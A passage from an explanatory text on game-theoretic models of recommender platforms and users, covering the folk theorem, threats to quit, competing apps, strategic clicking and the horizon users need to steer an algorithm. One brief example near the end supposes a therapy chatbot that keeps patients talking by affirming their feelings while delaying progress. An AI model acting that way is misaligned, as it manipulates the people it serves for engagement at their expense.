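which holds when δ is at least 0.604. For *x* = 0 the comparison is between 24/(1 − δ) and 144, so δ must be at least 0.833. The number of visits cancels out of the general condition, which is δ ≥ 5(1 − *x*)/6. Feeds that are better for the user need a more patient platform, because a breach lengthens each visit by a larger factor: sixfold from *x* = 0, but only about two and a half times from *x* = 0.275.

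The user needs no patience. She already makes her best number of visits before any breach, and after one she expects *x* = 1 for ever, so staying away is her best immediate choice. The platform then has no reason to improve the feed, since she won't be there to see it. Quitting for good is therefore part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

These thresholds are easy to meet if δ reflects only how the company discounts future earnings. At 10% a year, its weekly discount factor is about 0.998. But δ must also account for the chance that the user leaves for reasons unrelated to the feed. If a newcomer has a one-in-five chance of dropping the app each week whatever it shows her, the platform's effective discount factor is about 0.8. That is enough to sustain *x* = 0.275 but not *x* = 0, so the model predicts worse treatment for people who are likely to leave anyway.

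### The folk theorem

The same reasoning works for a patient platform at any *x* below 0.75, not just 0 or 0.275, and also for weeks in which the user visits more often than she would like. This is an instance of the folk theorem. It says that when sufficiently patient players repeat a game without end, any average payoffs they could actually produce can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the level the others could hold that player down to. In this game that level is 0 for both players, because the platform can make the feed worthless and the user can stay away.

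Some of the outcomes that the threat of a permanent break can sustain are:

| *x* | Visits | Minutes | User surplus | Platform's δ at least | User's δ at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 24 | 18 | 0.833 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 48 | 9.6 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 0.275 | 7.6 | 36.1 | 7.22 | 0.604 | 0 |
| 0.275 | 15 | 71.3 | 0.4 | 0.604 | 0.948 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 28 | 2 | 0.417 | 0 |

With *x* = 0.1 and 16 visits, both players do better than when the platform commits first. The user visits more often than she would otherwise choose for such a feed, and in return the platform keeps it fairly clean. With *x* = 0.275 and 15 visits, almost all the benefit goes to the platform. The user keeps visiting that often because she expects the feed to become worthless if she ever cuts back.

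The folk theorem gets its name from its obscure origin. Several game theorists of the 1950s believed that rational players would cooperate if a game went on long enough, but nobody had published a proof. According to the prize committee's paper, Robert Aumann gave the first precise and general statement, with a proof, in 1959. His players cared only about their long-run average payoff. Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) dealt with players who discount the future. It used the kind of threat in this example, where everyone returns permanently to an equilibrium of the one-round game after a breach. Aumann and Lloyd Shapley in 1976, and Ariel Rubinstein in 1976 and 1979, showed that subgame-perfect equilibria can reach the full range of outcomes without discounting.

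Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the corresponding result for two players who do discount. Friedman's threat can sustain only outcomes that both players prefer to an equilibrium of the one-round game. Fudenberg and Maskin used harsher but temporary punishments, in which each player holds the other to the floor for a set number of rounds before both return to the agreed play. Here the two methods sustain the same outcomes, because the one-round equilibria already leave both players at 0.

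The theorem shows which outcomes are possible when players are patient, but not which of them will occur. A repeated feed game can have many equilibria, so a modeller who reports that "the" equilibrium is good for users has chosen one and should explain why. Schelling argued that people often coordinate on an option that stands out. For example, when asked to name the same whole number as a stranger, most people say 1. By that logic, "no tempting items" might be easier to agree on than "27.5% tempting items", but Schelling held that only evidence about people could settle such questions.

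If users don't think ahead, the set shrinks. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, analysed a patient player who faces a series of short-sighted ones, such as a manufacturer with a reputation for quality whose customers each buy once. In equilibrium, each short-sighted player's move must be a best response in the current round. In the feed game this means *n* = 4*v*, which rules out the rows with 15 and 16 visits and limits the platform to 36.1 minutes. Every *x* from 0 to 0.75 is still possible.

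If the game has a known last week, the platform has no future visits to lose in that week and sets *x* = 1, so the user doesn't come. The platform then has no future visits to protect in the week before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that experiments nonetheless find cooperation in long but finite games. They show that cooperation can be restored by a small chance of facing an "irrational" opponent, who keeps to the agreement or punishes breaches even when this lowers their own payoff. But the right kind of irrationality can produce almost any outcome, so the problem of selecting an equilibrium returns.

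### Whether a user can observe *x*

The threat to quit works only if the user can notice a breach. A jump to *x* = 1 would be obvious, but a small increase would not. Suppose she sees 40 items a week. With *x* = 0.275 she should expect 11 tempting ones. If the platform raises *x* to 0.35, she should expect 14, but she would also see 14 or more by chance in roughly one week in five if *x* had stayed at 0.275. If she quits whenever she sees 14, she will soon quit by mistake, but if she waits for clear proof, the platform can keep *x* slightly above 0.275 all the time.

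Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, show that the folk theorem still holds despite this kind of noise if the signals everyone sees allow players to tell, statistically, who has deviated. In the feed game, a record of visits and of tempting items shown would allow this. A record of total minutes might not, because the total can rise either when the platform makes the feed more tempting or when the user visits more often.

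If the user's evidence is perfect but she discovers a breach only after *k* weeks, the platform collects *k* weeks of inflated minutes, and δ must satisfy δ*ᵏ* ≥ 5(1 − *x*)/6. A four-week delay raises the minimum δ from 0.604 to 0.882 for *x* = 0.275 and from 0.833 to 0.955 for *x* = 0.

Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin also assume that each short-sighted player knows everything that has happened earlier in the game. A new user doesn't know how the platform treated earlier users, so reputation can discipline the platform only if someone passes that information on. The platforms themselves may not be reliable sources. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) models a user choosing among items from several platforms, each of which reports how relevant its own items are. Strategic reporting can cancel the benefit of the wider choice unless the system also assesses how credible the reports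 are.

### Whether the threat to quit is believable

Quitting for good is subgame perfect because neither player could gain by abandoning the break alone. But both could gain by abandoning it together, since the platform loses 36.1 minutes and the user loses a surplus of 7.22 for each week apart. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, are sceptical of such threats. After a breach, one player could propose carrying on as before, and if both expect that to happen, the threat deters nobody. They require, at a minimum, that no stage of the players' plan be worse for both of them than another stage. A punishment must therefore leave the player who imposes it no worse off than before.

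For *x* = 0.275 there is such a punishment. After a breach, the platform has to show no tempting items for two weeks, while the user makes only 2.75 visits a week. The platform gets 5.5 minutes a week. The user gets a surplus of about 7.3, slightly above her usual 7.22, so she has no reason to end the punishment early. If the platform cheats again, the two weeks restart. With a discount factor of 0.95 for both players, this punishment deters a breach, provided the plan also penalises the user for visiting the clean feed more often.

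For *x* = 0 there isn't, because the user already has 18, the most the game can give her. Punishing the platform always lowers her payoff, so she would rather forgive it. Farrell and Maskin's theorem, applied to all the feeds for which she makes her preferred number of visits, leaves only those with *x* above about 0.254. The prospect of forgiveness therefore rules out the feeds that are much better for her than the one the platform would have chosen as leader.

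This objection assumes that the user and the platform can negotiate. A single user has no one at a large platform to negotiate with, but she may get a message saying that her feed has improved, and she can always decide on her own to give it another chance. Leaving for good would also be a considerable loss for people like the students surveyed by Bursztyn and colleagues, who on average wanted to be paid to give up TikTok while others stayed on it.

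The user can deter a breach by leaving only temporarily. A breach from *x* = 0.275 gains the platform 55.1 minutes, and it loses 36.1 for each week she is away, so a two-week absence outweighs the gain if δ is above about 0.83. A breach from *x* = 0 gains 120 minutes and the platform loses only 24 for each week away, so she has to stay away for six weeks, and δ must be at least about 0.95. If she usually comes back sooner, the platform can profitably show her a worse feed.

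Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, reach a similar conclusion in a model without deliberate threats. Each item makes their user more or less satisfied, and her satisfaction determines how likely she is to continue. Once she has left, the platform cannot influence her, and a factor they call friction reduces her chance of returning. Higher friction usually lowers the platform's revenue, but in one of their examples it also raises engagement. When users are hard to win back, the platform chooses content that satisfies them more, even though that content earns less immediately. Push notifications reduce friction, so on this account an app that can use them has less reason to satisfy its users.

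All this assumes that the platform sets *x* separately for each user. If it sets one *x* for everybody, a single departure barely affects it, so a threat to leave is effective only if many users make it. If they do leave, the platform may lose more than just those users. In *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025), users who care about quality also supply much of it, so their departure makes the platform less attractive to those who stay and can send even a large platform into decline.

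### Rival platforms, or none

If a rival app opens that would give the user 1 unit of value in the time each visit takes, a visit's net value falls to 2 − 4*x*. Repeating the platform-first calculation then gives *x* = 0.15 instead of 0.275, and the platform gets 19.6 minutes from 5.6 visits. If instead an alternative disappears and each visit's net value rises by 1, the platform raises *x* to 0.4 and still gets 57.6 minutes. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022) describes the extreme case, where a platform without rivals can attract users with any reasonably acceptable service.

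A rival can also make the user worse off, because the two apps may compete for time she has already decided to spend. Suppose she has 60 minutes a week and visits the two apps in turn until the time is up. If both have *x* = 0, each gets 30 minutes. If one raises *x* to 0.275, its visits last 4.75 minutes, compared with 2 for the other, and it gets about 42 of the 60 minutes. If the other then does the same, each gets 30 minutes again, but she makes fewer visits and each is worth less to her. The total value of her visits, before subtracting what her time is worth, falls from 90 to 24.

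Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, study both effects in one model. The platforms first choose how addictive to make their services. The user sees these choices, decides which services to join and then divides her attention among them. A more addictive service is less attractive to join but takes more of her attention once she has joined. When she has attention to spare, a lone platform makes its service very addictive. Competition reduces this because she can refuse to join one service and still use the others. When her attention is scarce, addictiveness can no longer increase the total attention she gives and only shifts it between platforms. More competition then makes the services more addictive and leaves her worse off. If raising addictiveness costs money, the platforms may also make their services too addictive to maximise their joint profits.

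Their user observes addictiveness before she joins, so she does not need to detect a breach. They also assume that platforms sell attention. If platforms instead earned only a price that did not depend on time spent, they would set addictiveness to zero.

Competition also splits the data from which recommenders learn. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* makes the quality of a platform's recommendations depend on how many users it has attracted, and finds that competition has an ambiguous effect on users' wellbeing. In the feed game, *v* would then depend on other people's visits as well as on *x*, so a user who leaves a large platform for a cleaner rival may get worse recommendations until others follow her.

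## Modelling users who act with future recommendations in mind

The user in the feed game could choose only how often to visit. Cen and colleagues (2023) instead model a user who chooses what to click with her later feed in mind, and they work out how this affects the platform.

### How the platform forms its belief

Before play begins, the platform announces a list of user models and an algorithm. Each model describes one kind of user by the probability that she would click on each item. The platform's belief is a set of weights on these models, and the algorithm turns the current belief into a feed. The user studies the models and the algorithm, then chooses a strategy that gives the probability of each reaction to each item and never changes it.

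After each reaction, the platform uses Bayes' rule to update the models' weights. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability of the reaction under that model, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

Suppose a service offers 10 horror films and 10 comedies. (The example follows one in the paper, with numbers invented for illustration.) The service has three user models:

- The horror fan clicks on 80% of horror films and on no comedies.
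- The comedy fan does the reverse.
- The omnivore clicks on 80% of everything.

The comedy-fan, horror-fan and omnivore models start with equal weight. If the user clicks on a horror film, the comedy-fan model's weight drops to zero, because such a click is impossible under that model, and the other two rise to one half each. If she then ignores a comedy, which has probability 1 under the horror-fan model and 0.2 under the omnivore model, their weights become 5/6 and 1/6. Ignoring a second comedy raises the horror-fan model's weight to 96%, but a single click on a comedy would rule that model out permanently.

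The algorithm usually recommends films in proportion to their predicted click probabilities, but occasionally picks one at random. A user it classifies as a horror fan therefore gets almost only horror, while one it classifies as liking all genres equally gets an even mix.

### Naive and strategic users

A naive user responds to each item *z* with the behaviour *b* that maximises *U*(*z*, *b*). Her strategy is the same under every algorithm, so the fixed-behaviour assumption holds for her.

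A strategic user considers where the platform's belief will end up. She chooses the strategy *q* that maximises

min over *μ* of *Ū*(*μ*, *q*)

where *μ* is a belief on which the platform might settle if she follows *q*, and *Ū* is her expected payoff per item from the feed which that belief produces. She takes the minimum because the platform might settle on any of several beliefs, and she prepares for the worst of them.

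To find these beliefs, Cen and colleagues use a globally stable set, a group of user models that eventually receives all the weight, with probability 1, whatever weights the platform began with (as long as none was zero). The full list of models is always such a set, but a smaller one is more informative. A method by the economists Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii narrows the list by removing any model if another predicts the user's behaviour better whatever the platform currently believes, then repeating the test on those that remain. The test has to cover every belief because the platform's belief determines the feed, and therefore which reactions the platform sees.

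In the film example, one model always survives. It is the horror fan if the user clicks on some horror films and no comedies, the comedy fan if she clicks on some comedies and no horror films, and the omnivore if she clicks on both.

The strategic user's rule is a best response to the announced algorithm. The outcome need not be a Stackelberg equilibrium, because the model takes the algorithm as given and doesn't require it to be the platform's best choice given how users will respond.

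### When both sides gain

Suppose the user likes 8 of the horror films and 2 of the comedies. Her payoff is 1 for clicking on a film she likes, −1 for clicking on one she dislikes, and 0 for ignoring a film. The platform gets 1 from every click.

If she is naive, she clicks on all ten of her favourites. The platform concludes that she is an omnivore and shows her an even mix, of which she likes half. She and the platform each get 0.5 per film. If she ignores the two comedies, the platform concludes that she is a horror fan, and she likes 80% of what it shows her. Both payoffs rise to just under 0.8 because the random picks lower them slightly.

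To account for the effort of acting against one's taste, the model also subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between the user's rule and the naive one. Here the effort is negligible because, if 2% of the picks are random, one of her two comedies turns up only once in 500 films.

The calculation covers only the long run, so it leaves out what she misses while the platform is still learning. With discounting, those losses would count. Suppose the platform takes *k* films to move her to the horror feed. Until then, she loses 0.1 per film by ignoring the comedies, and afterwards she gains 0.3 per film. With a discount factor δ per film, ignoring the comedies is worthwhile only if δ*ᵏ* is above 1/4. For *k* = 20, δ must be at least 0.933, and for *k* = 1,000 at least 0.9986. By leaving out discounting, Cen and colleagues avoid some difficult calculations.

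They prove that in this setting a user gains from strategising whenever her favourites lie on both sides of the platform's division and she likes a larger share of one side than of the other. If all her favourites were horror films, naive clicking would already give her the horror feed. The gain here depends on the platform being misspecified, meaning that no model on its list matches how she would naturally behave. If the list included a model of a user who clicks on exactly her ten favourites, the platform would respond to her naive clicking by showing her almost nothing else.

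The platform's gain depends on the payoffs, not on misspecification. A naive user clicks only on films she likes, so her payoff equals the platform's. Strategising can only raise her payoff. The platform's payoff is never lower than hers, because a click on a film she dislikes raises the platform's payoff and lowers hers. So the platform gets at least as much from the strategic user as from the naive one, whatever algorithm and list of models it uses.

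This argument holds only if the user's and the platform's payoffs are at least partly aligned. Suppose a click on a comedy earned the platform five times as much as a click on a horror film. Naive clicking would earn the platform 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 per film, and strategic clicking only 0.8. The general version of the result covers cases where the user's payoff from a reaction is either the same as the platform's or its negative, depending on the item.

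### What the platform's data now get wrong

The strategic user's record correctly shows that she likes 8 of the 10 horror films, but wrongly shows that she likes none of the comedies. The platform can't detect this error from its click figures, which have risen from 50 to 80 clicks per 100 films. The error does no harm as long as the algorithm stays the same, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the record for another purpose, such as deciding which comedies to license or forecasting how a new algorithm would perform.

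Such a forecast can fail for a user who likes 8 horror films and 5 comedies. A horror feed gives her a payoff of 0.8 per film and a mixed feed gives her 0.65, so she still ignores all comedies. The platform considers showing films labelled "toxic" only 1% as often as before. The label happens to cover the 8 horror films she likes and the 5 comedies she dislikes.

The platform assumes she clicks on 80% of horror films, whichever they are. It therefore forecasts that the new algorithm would slightly lower its payoff, because the random picks would include a larger share of comedies, and it would reject the change if it trusted this forecast. But under the new algorithm, a horror feed would consist mostly of the two horror films she dislikes and would be worth only about 0.04 to her, while a comedy feed would consist almost entirely of the five comedies she likes. She would start to ignore horror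 films and click on those comedies, which would raise the platform's payoff to about 0.99.

The example is contrived, and Cen and colleagues claim only that cases like it exist. The platform fails partly because the user changes her behaviour and partly because its model of her was too crude to distinguish one horror film from another. With these three models, the platform would misjudge even a naive user with the same tastes, since the omnivore model predicts 0.8 clicks per film and she would make 0.65.

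A more general result holds even without the second cause, when the platform's list is so detailed that some model on it comes close to any behaviour the user might choose. For any algorithm, there is still a user and a very similar algorithm for which the forecast is badly wrong. The proof constructs a user who does best when the platform's payoff is either very high or very low. Two opposite ways of behaving are then almost equally good for her, and a tiny change in the algorithm makes her switch. The result shows that accurate user models don't guarantee accurate forecasts. Probably few people have such preferences, so it doesn't show that large errors are common. With naive users, the platform can make its forecasting error as small as it likes by using a detailed enough list, provided that similar beliefs produce similar feeds.

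Neither result on forecasts requires the payoffs to be aligned or opposed. A platform could try to correct the data by working out what each user really wants and how she would respond to any feed. Cen and colleagues think this is impractical on a large service, because users differ so much and have so many reasons to strategise.

### How a better list of user models can lower payoffs

A richer set of models can make both the recommender system and a strategic user worse off, although engineers usually expect it to improve recommendations or at least do no harm.

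Suppose she likes 5 horror films and 1 comedy, and the fans and the omnivore on the platform's list now click on 99% of the films of their kind. If she clicked naively, she would get a mixed feed and a payoff of 0.3. Instead, she ignores the comedy and gets the horror feed, and she and the platform each receive 0.5.

The engineers notice that this supposed horror fan ignores half of the horror films, so they add a fourth model, of a user who clicks on half of everything. In a typical run, she clicks on one of two horror films and ignores two comedies. The horror-fan model gives this run a probability of 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, and the new model gives it 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. So the platform settles on the new model and shows her a mixed feed.

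To pass for a horror fan again, she would have to click on about 85% of the horror films, including most of the ones she dislikes, and her payoff would be about 0.15 per film. She does better by clicking naively on all six of her favourites and accepting the mixed feed. Both payoffs have fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, although the new model predicted her earlier clicks better than any of the old ones.

The platform had benefited from a misunderstanding that the user deliberately maintained. The new model ended the misunderstanding without describing her tastes correctly. A model of someone who clicks on exactly her six favourites would have raised both payoffs to nearly 1, but engineers can't easily know in advance whether an addition includes the right model. Cen and colleagues report that a richer list never lowers the platform's payoff when users are naive, though this follows directly from the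 assumption that a richer list never lowers that payoff when users' behaviour stays the same.

### Motives that better user models don't remove

An earlier version of the model, in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trust in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and Madry, 2022), includes two users with other reasons to strategise. One is sometimes in the mood for comedies and sometimes for dramas. The platform estimates a single taste between the two and recommends films that are half comic and half serious, which she never wants. She may do better by using the service in only one of her moods. Even if the platform learned that she has two tastes, it still wouldn't know which mood she was in on a given night.

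The other user wants to hide something about herself, such as her height. She skips items that would reveal it, so the platform misjudges her other tastes. She is trying to prevent the platform from modelling her accurately, so here the distortion comes from a mismatch between the two sides' aims.

### New users who exaggerate what sets them apart

Distorted behaviour can also harm users when the platform's goals are exactly the same as theirs. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) shows this with a signalling game, in which one player's actions can inform or mislead another player who knows less. The user knows her tastes, and the platform has to infer them from what she watches.

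The platform first commits to a policy for what it will recommend after each possible viewing history. In the cold start that follows, a new user has little history, so the platform shows her a variety of content to learn what she likes. She plans what share of each kind to watch, but chance affects how much she actually watches. In the last stage, the platform recommends one kind of content according to its policy. A discount factor determines how much this stage matters to her compared with the cold start.

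Haupt and colleagues illustrate the game with a majority and a minority, and the following example has the same structure but different numbers. There are three kinds of content:

| | Majority content | Mainstream content | Minority content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that majority users like (70% of users) | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Share that minority users like (30% of users) | 0% | 90% | 90% |

Watching an item is worth 1 to a user who likes it and −1 to one who doesn't. A user who plans to watch everything of one kind watches one such item on average during the cold start. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution, so a user who plans to watch 90% of a kind has a 41% chance of watching none of it during the cold start. The last stage is worth 5 times the share of the recommended content that the user likes.

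Suppose the platform recommends minority content to anyone who has watched some of it or has watched nothing, and majority content to everyone else. A minority user who watches whatever she likes has a 24% chance of watching some majority content and no minority content. The platform then classifies her as a majority user and she loses 4.5, so her expected loss is about 1.09. Skipping all majority content removes this risk and loses her only 0.9, so she skips it. Majority users have no reason to change what they watch.

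The platform's policy is its best response to this behaviour, because everyone who watches mainstream content is now a majority user and users who watch nothing are slightly more likely to belong to the minority. Haupt and colleagues call this a naive platform equilibrium, because the platform takes what users watch at face value while the users anticipate what it will do.

In this equilibrium a minority user gets 5.4 in total and a majority user about 6.2. If the platform ignored what people watched and recommended mainstream content to everybody, a minority user would get 6.3 and a majority user 6.4. The platform doesn't discover this because its data contain no cases of minority users watching mainstream content.

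With the same tastes, there is also an equilibrium without distortion. If minority users watched mainstream content, the platform would learn that everyone likes it and would recommend it to anyone whose group it couldn't identify. Minority users, who enjoy it as much as their own content, would then have no reason to skip it. They would get 6.3 and majority users about 6.7. A single minority user can't bring about this equilibrium alone, because as long as the others skip mainstream content, watching it makes her look like a majority user. Haupt and colleagues prove more generally that, with two groups, each member of a group that distorts its viewing would be at least as well off if the other members watched what they liked.

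The example still has an undistorted equilibrium because minority users are indifferent between two kinds of content. According to another of their theorems, undistorted viewing by everyone can't be an equilibrium if users are patient enough, the platform serves at least two kinds of content, no user is indifferent between those kinds, and every user likes some but not all of the content of each kind.

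Haupt and colleagues also argue that minority users watch items typical of their group that they don't enjoy, and so appear more stereotypical than they are. In the example, watching such items would help only a minority user who also watched mainstream content, and only slightly.

### Three remedies and what they cost

A platform that foresaw the distortion could choose its policy to account for it. Since the platform wants what its users want, the Stackelberg equilibrium would be at least as good for users overall. But the platform would need to know how tastes are distributed, and most of its data come from people who may be strategising. Haupt and colleagues suggest relying more on explicit feedback, such as follows or a "not interested" button, because users can give it without watching anything. Users can give explicit feedback strategically too, and one TikTok user surveyed by Haupt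 and colleagues reported liking videos they didn't enjoy to steer the feed.

They propose three changes that require less knowledge. One is to treat the minority as larger than it appears in the data, much as engineers rebalance a training set. Suppose the minority made up 20% of users and people watched as in the first equilibrium. The platform would recommend majority content to those who had watched nothing. If it counted the minority as 30%, it would recommend minority content to them instead. Out of every 100 users, about 8 minority users would gain 0.9 on each later item and about 12 majority users would lose 1, so users as a whole would be worse off.

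With an automatic incognito mode, the platform would promise users that it will ignore their viewing of content that is weak evidence of their tastes. Provided they believe the promise, minority users in the example could watch mainstream content without risk to their recommendations, and the equilibrium in which they skip it would disappear. Users would not have to turn the mode on themselves, as they do with Spotify's setting for individual tracks. However, the platform would have less evidence about people who have watched little besides the ignored content, so some of them may get worse recommendations.

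The platform could also change what it shows during the cold start. Ideally, this content is both enjoyable and informative, but these goals often conflict because content that everyone likes doesn't distinguish one group from another. If the platform replaced the mainstream content in the example with equal amounts of the other two kinds, a minority user who watched what she liked would enjoy 1.35 items on average instead of 1.8, but the chance that she left no sign of her group's taste would fall from 41% to 26%.

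### How the assumptions differ

| | Cen and colleagues | Haupt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | The user's and the platform's may differ | Identical |
| Period of learning | Without end | Only the cold start |
| User's view of time | Only the long run counts | A discount factor weighs the future against the cold start |
| Role of chance | Disappears as data accumulate | Can lead to the wrong recommendation |
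| Other users | None | Their viewing changes what the platform infers from hers |
| Main harm | Misleading data when the platform changes | Lost enjoyment and poorer recommendations |

In both models a user hides a real taste, but the models differ on when she would stop. The minority user skips mainstream content because the platform has too little evidence about her. If the cold start were five times as long, her chance of being mistaken for a majority user would drop to about 1%, and she would lose far more by skipping than she gained. The film viewer's platform has unlimited evidence but no user model that suits her, so she keeps skipping comedies for as long as the list stays the same. Comparing new accounts with old ones could therefore help show which motive matters more in practice.

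Both models assume that users know exactly how the algorithm works. Cen and colleagues say that imperfect knowledge would only make the effects worse, but leave the proof to later work. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that people act on folk theories of the algorithm, which may be wrong. A user who misunderstands the algorithm might hide a taste for no benefit, and the platform would still collect distorted data. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people give feedback to recommenders, warns that algorithms may misread strategic behaviour and become less accurate.

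Boutilier and colleagues expect most users not to strategise, and think that those who do will often just be trying to help creators they like. However, about 60% of the 100 TikTok users surveyed by Haupt and colleagues reported acting to influence their feed. This is evidence that people try to steer recommendations, but not that they do so with as much foresight as users have in the models.

Some users also act on behalf of others, which neither model accounts for. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* reviews research in which TikTok users followed and shared certain accounts partly to counter the suppression of marginalised identities in other people's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) criticises existing models of self-interested users for ignoring that one person's recommendations depend on what others do. This criticism applies fully to the film example, where the platform's list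 of user models never changes, but less to the signalling game, where minority users affect one another through what the platform infers about their group.

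## Modelling users who commit first: how far ahead they must look

In the models of Cen and Haupt and their colleagues, the platform announces its algorithm and users respond to it. Ali Shirali's theory paper *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* reverses the order. Users commit to a way of reacting to each item, and the algorithm then shows them whatever will get the most engagement given those reactions. Shirali asks how many items ahead users must plan before they benefit from steering the algorithm towards what they value.

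### The players and the session

The user has the two systems from Kleinberg and colleagues' model. System 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and system 1 then decides for how long. System 2 cannot decide again until system 1 stops engaging, so one "item" can be a whole run of autoplayed videos. The item's reward is what the run is worth to system 2 on average.

Shirali gives the example of a user who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. In the evening, she may want only that singer. The model treats her as two different types, because a type is what a user wants from one session.

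The algorithm is given how common each type is and how each one reacts, but not which type it is serving. After each recommendation, it uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the user's type based on whether she engaged. To keep the mathematics simple, the model assumes that the algorithm learns nothing from how long she stayed. This is a big simplification, because real platforms rely heavily on watch time, but it makes no difference when all types stay equally long, as in the example below.

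Each type of user is a leader, and the algorithm is the only follower. In equilibrium, the algorithm's recommendations are a best response to the strategies of all the types. No type can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs, after accounting for how the algorithm would respond. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium between users and the algorithm, and a Nash equilibrium among the types.

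A session can start in two ways. Under algorithmic entry, the algorithm picks the first item. Under random entry, the user comes across the first item by chance, for instance when she arrives at a video platform, and the algorithm picks everything after it.

### What a refusal costs and what it signals

Suppose there are two items. The tempting one holds any user for 10 steps on average and the rewarding one for 4. Some users prefer the tempting item, so their interests match the algorithm's. The user in question gets a reward of 8 from the tempting item and 10 from the rewarding one. (Shirali's paper contains formulas but no numerical results, so the numbers here are only illustrations.)

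If she engages with the tempting item with probability *f*, that item gives the algorithm 10*f* steps on average. The rewarding item gives it 4, because she always engages with that one. Even an algorithm that knows her type will choose the rewarding item only if *f* is below 4/10.

| *f* | Steps from the tempting item | Steps from the rewarding item | Reward she gives up per tempting item shown | What the algorithm shows her once it knows her type |
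|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 | Tempting |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | Tempting |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4 | 4.8 | Either |
| 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 5.6 | Rewarding |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | Rewarding |

Weak refusal is a poor strategy for the user. At *f* = 0.5, she gives up half of the tempting item's reward, and the algorithm still gains nothing by showing her anything else.

Refusing the tempting item even once also proves that she is not a user who prefers it, because those users always engage with it. If *f* is below 0.4, the algorithm then shows her the rewarding item for the rest of the session. As in the signalling game of Haupt and colleagues, she has to turn down something she likes to show which type of user she is.

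### The critical horizon

Suppose the algorithm shows the tempting item first. If she always engages, she gets 8 from every item. If she refuses the first one, she gets nothing from it and 10 from each item afterwards. Over *T* items, she gets 8*T* by always engaging and 10(*T* − 1) by refusing the first, and these totals are equal at *T* = 5. Refusing means giving up 8 on the first item to gain 2 on each later one, so she needs four more items to break even.

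With a discount factor δ, refusing is better when δ is above 8/10, the ratio of the two rewards. Shirali converts δ into an effective horizon of 1/(1 − δ) items, which at δ = 0.8 is again 5. In general, the user steers the algorithm only if

effective horizon > *r*(rewarding) / (*r*(rewarding) − *r*(tempting))

where *r* is her reward. This is the critical horizon, and it is the same for both ways of starting a session. A user who looks further ahead than this refuses the tempting item every time, and so sees it at most once. One who looks less far ahead engages with it every time. She moves first, yet the algorithm gets exactly what it would have chosen for her.

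Refusing only some of the time is never best here. Relative to a user who gets the rewarding item from the start, at δ = 0.9 she loses 10 by always refusing, 10.4 by engaging 30% of the time and 20 by always engaging. At δ = 0.7 the same strategies lose 10, 9.6 and 6.7, so the order is reversed. Each refusal works equally well, so if one is worth making, she should make it immediately.

The loss from short-sightedness grows as the session goes on. After 100 items, the user who always engages has 800 and the one who refused has 990, a gap of 190. After 1,000 items the gap is 1,990. For users who look further ahead than the critical horizon, the loss stays below a fixed limit however long they continue.

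In the formula, the critical horizon depends only on how close the rewards are, not on the two engagement lengths. It is 2 items if the tempting item is worth 5 to the user, and 20 if it is worth 9.5. Shirali stresses that the horizon can be long and calls it the "burden of alignment". But the loss per item is small when the horizon is long, so a user who would have to look 20 items ahead loses only 0.5 on each item if she doesn't.

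The items can be modes of conversation rather than videos, as in Shirali's chatbot example, where the company charges for each call to the model. A student benefits from long conversations, so her interests match the company's, but an engineer wants a quick answer. A therapy chatbot might keep people talking by affirming their feelings while delaying real progress. The patient decides whether to engage with that mode, and the algorithm decides which mode to offer by default over weeks of therapy. If each decision covered a week and the rewards were 8 and 10, a patient who refused to engage would have to go a week without help, and refusing would be worthwhile only if she looked more than a month ahead.

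### How other users change the problem

So far the algorithm has opened with the tempting item, but whether it does so depends on the other types of user. Shirali proves that the algorithm's best response follows from a weighted sum. Each type has a weight, which is positive if its behaviour favours the tempting item and negative if it favours the rewarding one. The algorithm multiplies each weight by the probability it currently assigns to that type, adds up the results, and shows the tempting item if the total is zero or more. Shirali uses the term "margin" for the total over all types except the user's own.

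If an algorithm optimises only for the next item, a type's weight is the number of steps it spends on the tempting item minus the number it spends on the rewarding one. Suppose 65% of users prefer the rewarding item and refuse the tempting one, which gives them a weight of −4. The other 35% engage with both, so their weight is 10 − 4 = 6. Multiplying each weight by its group's share gives a total of −2.6 + 2.1 = −0.5, so the algorithm opens with the rewarding item. The majority never has to refuse anything, so their patience doesn't matter.

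The 35% minority can change this by refusing the rewarding item. Their weight then rises to 10, the total becomes −2.6 + 3.5 = 0.9, and the algorithm opens with the tempting item. Each member of the majority now has to refuse that item at the start of a session, and she will do so only if her horizon is longer than 5 items. Other users' strategies therefore determine whether she needs to look ahead, but not how far.

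A far-sighted algorithm is harder for users to influence. Suppose it has a discount factor of 0.9, that 90% of users refuse the tempting item, and that the other 10% engage with everything. Showing only the rewarding item is worth 40 steps in total. If the algorithm opens with the tempting item instead, it gets 100 steps from each user who engages and 36 from each who refuses, since it gets nothing from the first item and then switches to the rewarding one. The average is 42.4, which is more than 40, so the algorithm tests every user with the tempting item even though only one in ten will engage with it.

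Shirali notes that, for a given margin against the user, a more far-sighted algorithm responds to milder disengagement. But in this example the margin also grows with the algorithm's foresight, because testing brings benefits over more items, and this second effect is stronger.

### A small costly signal

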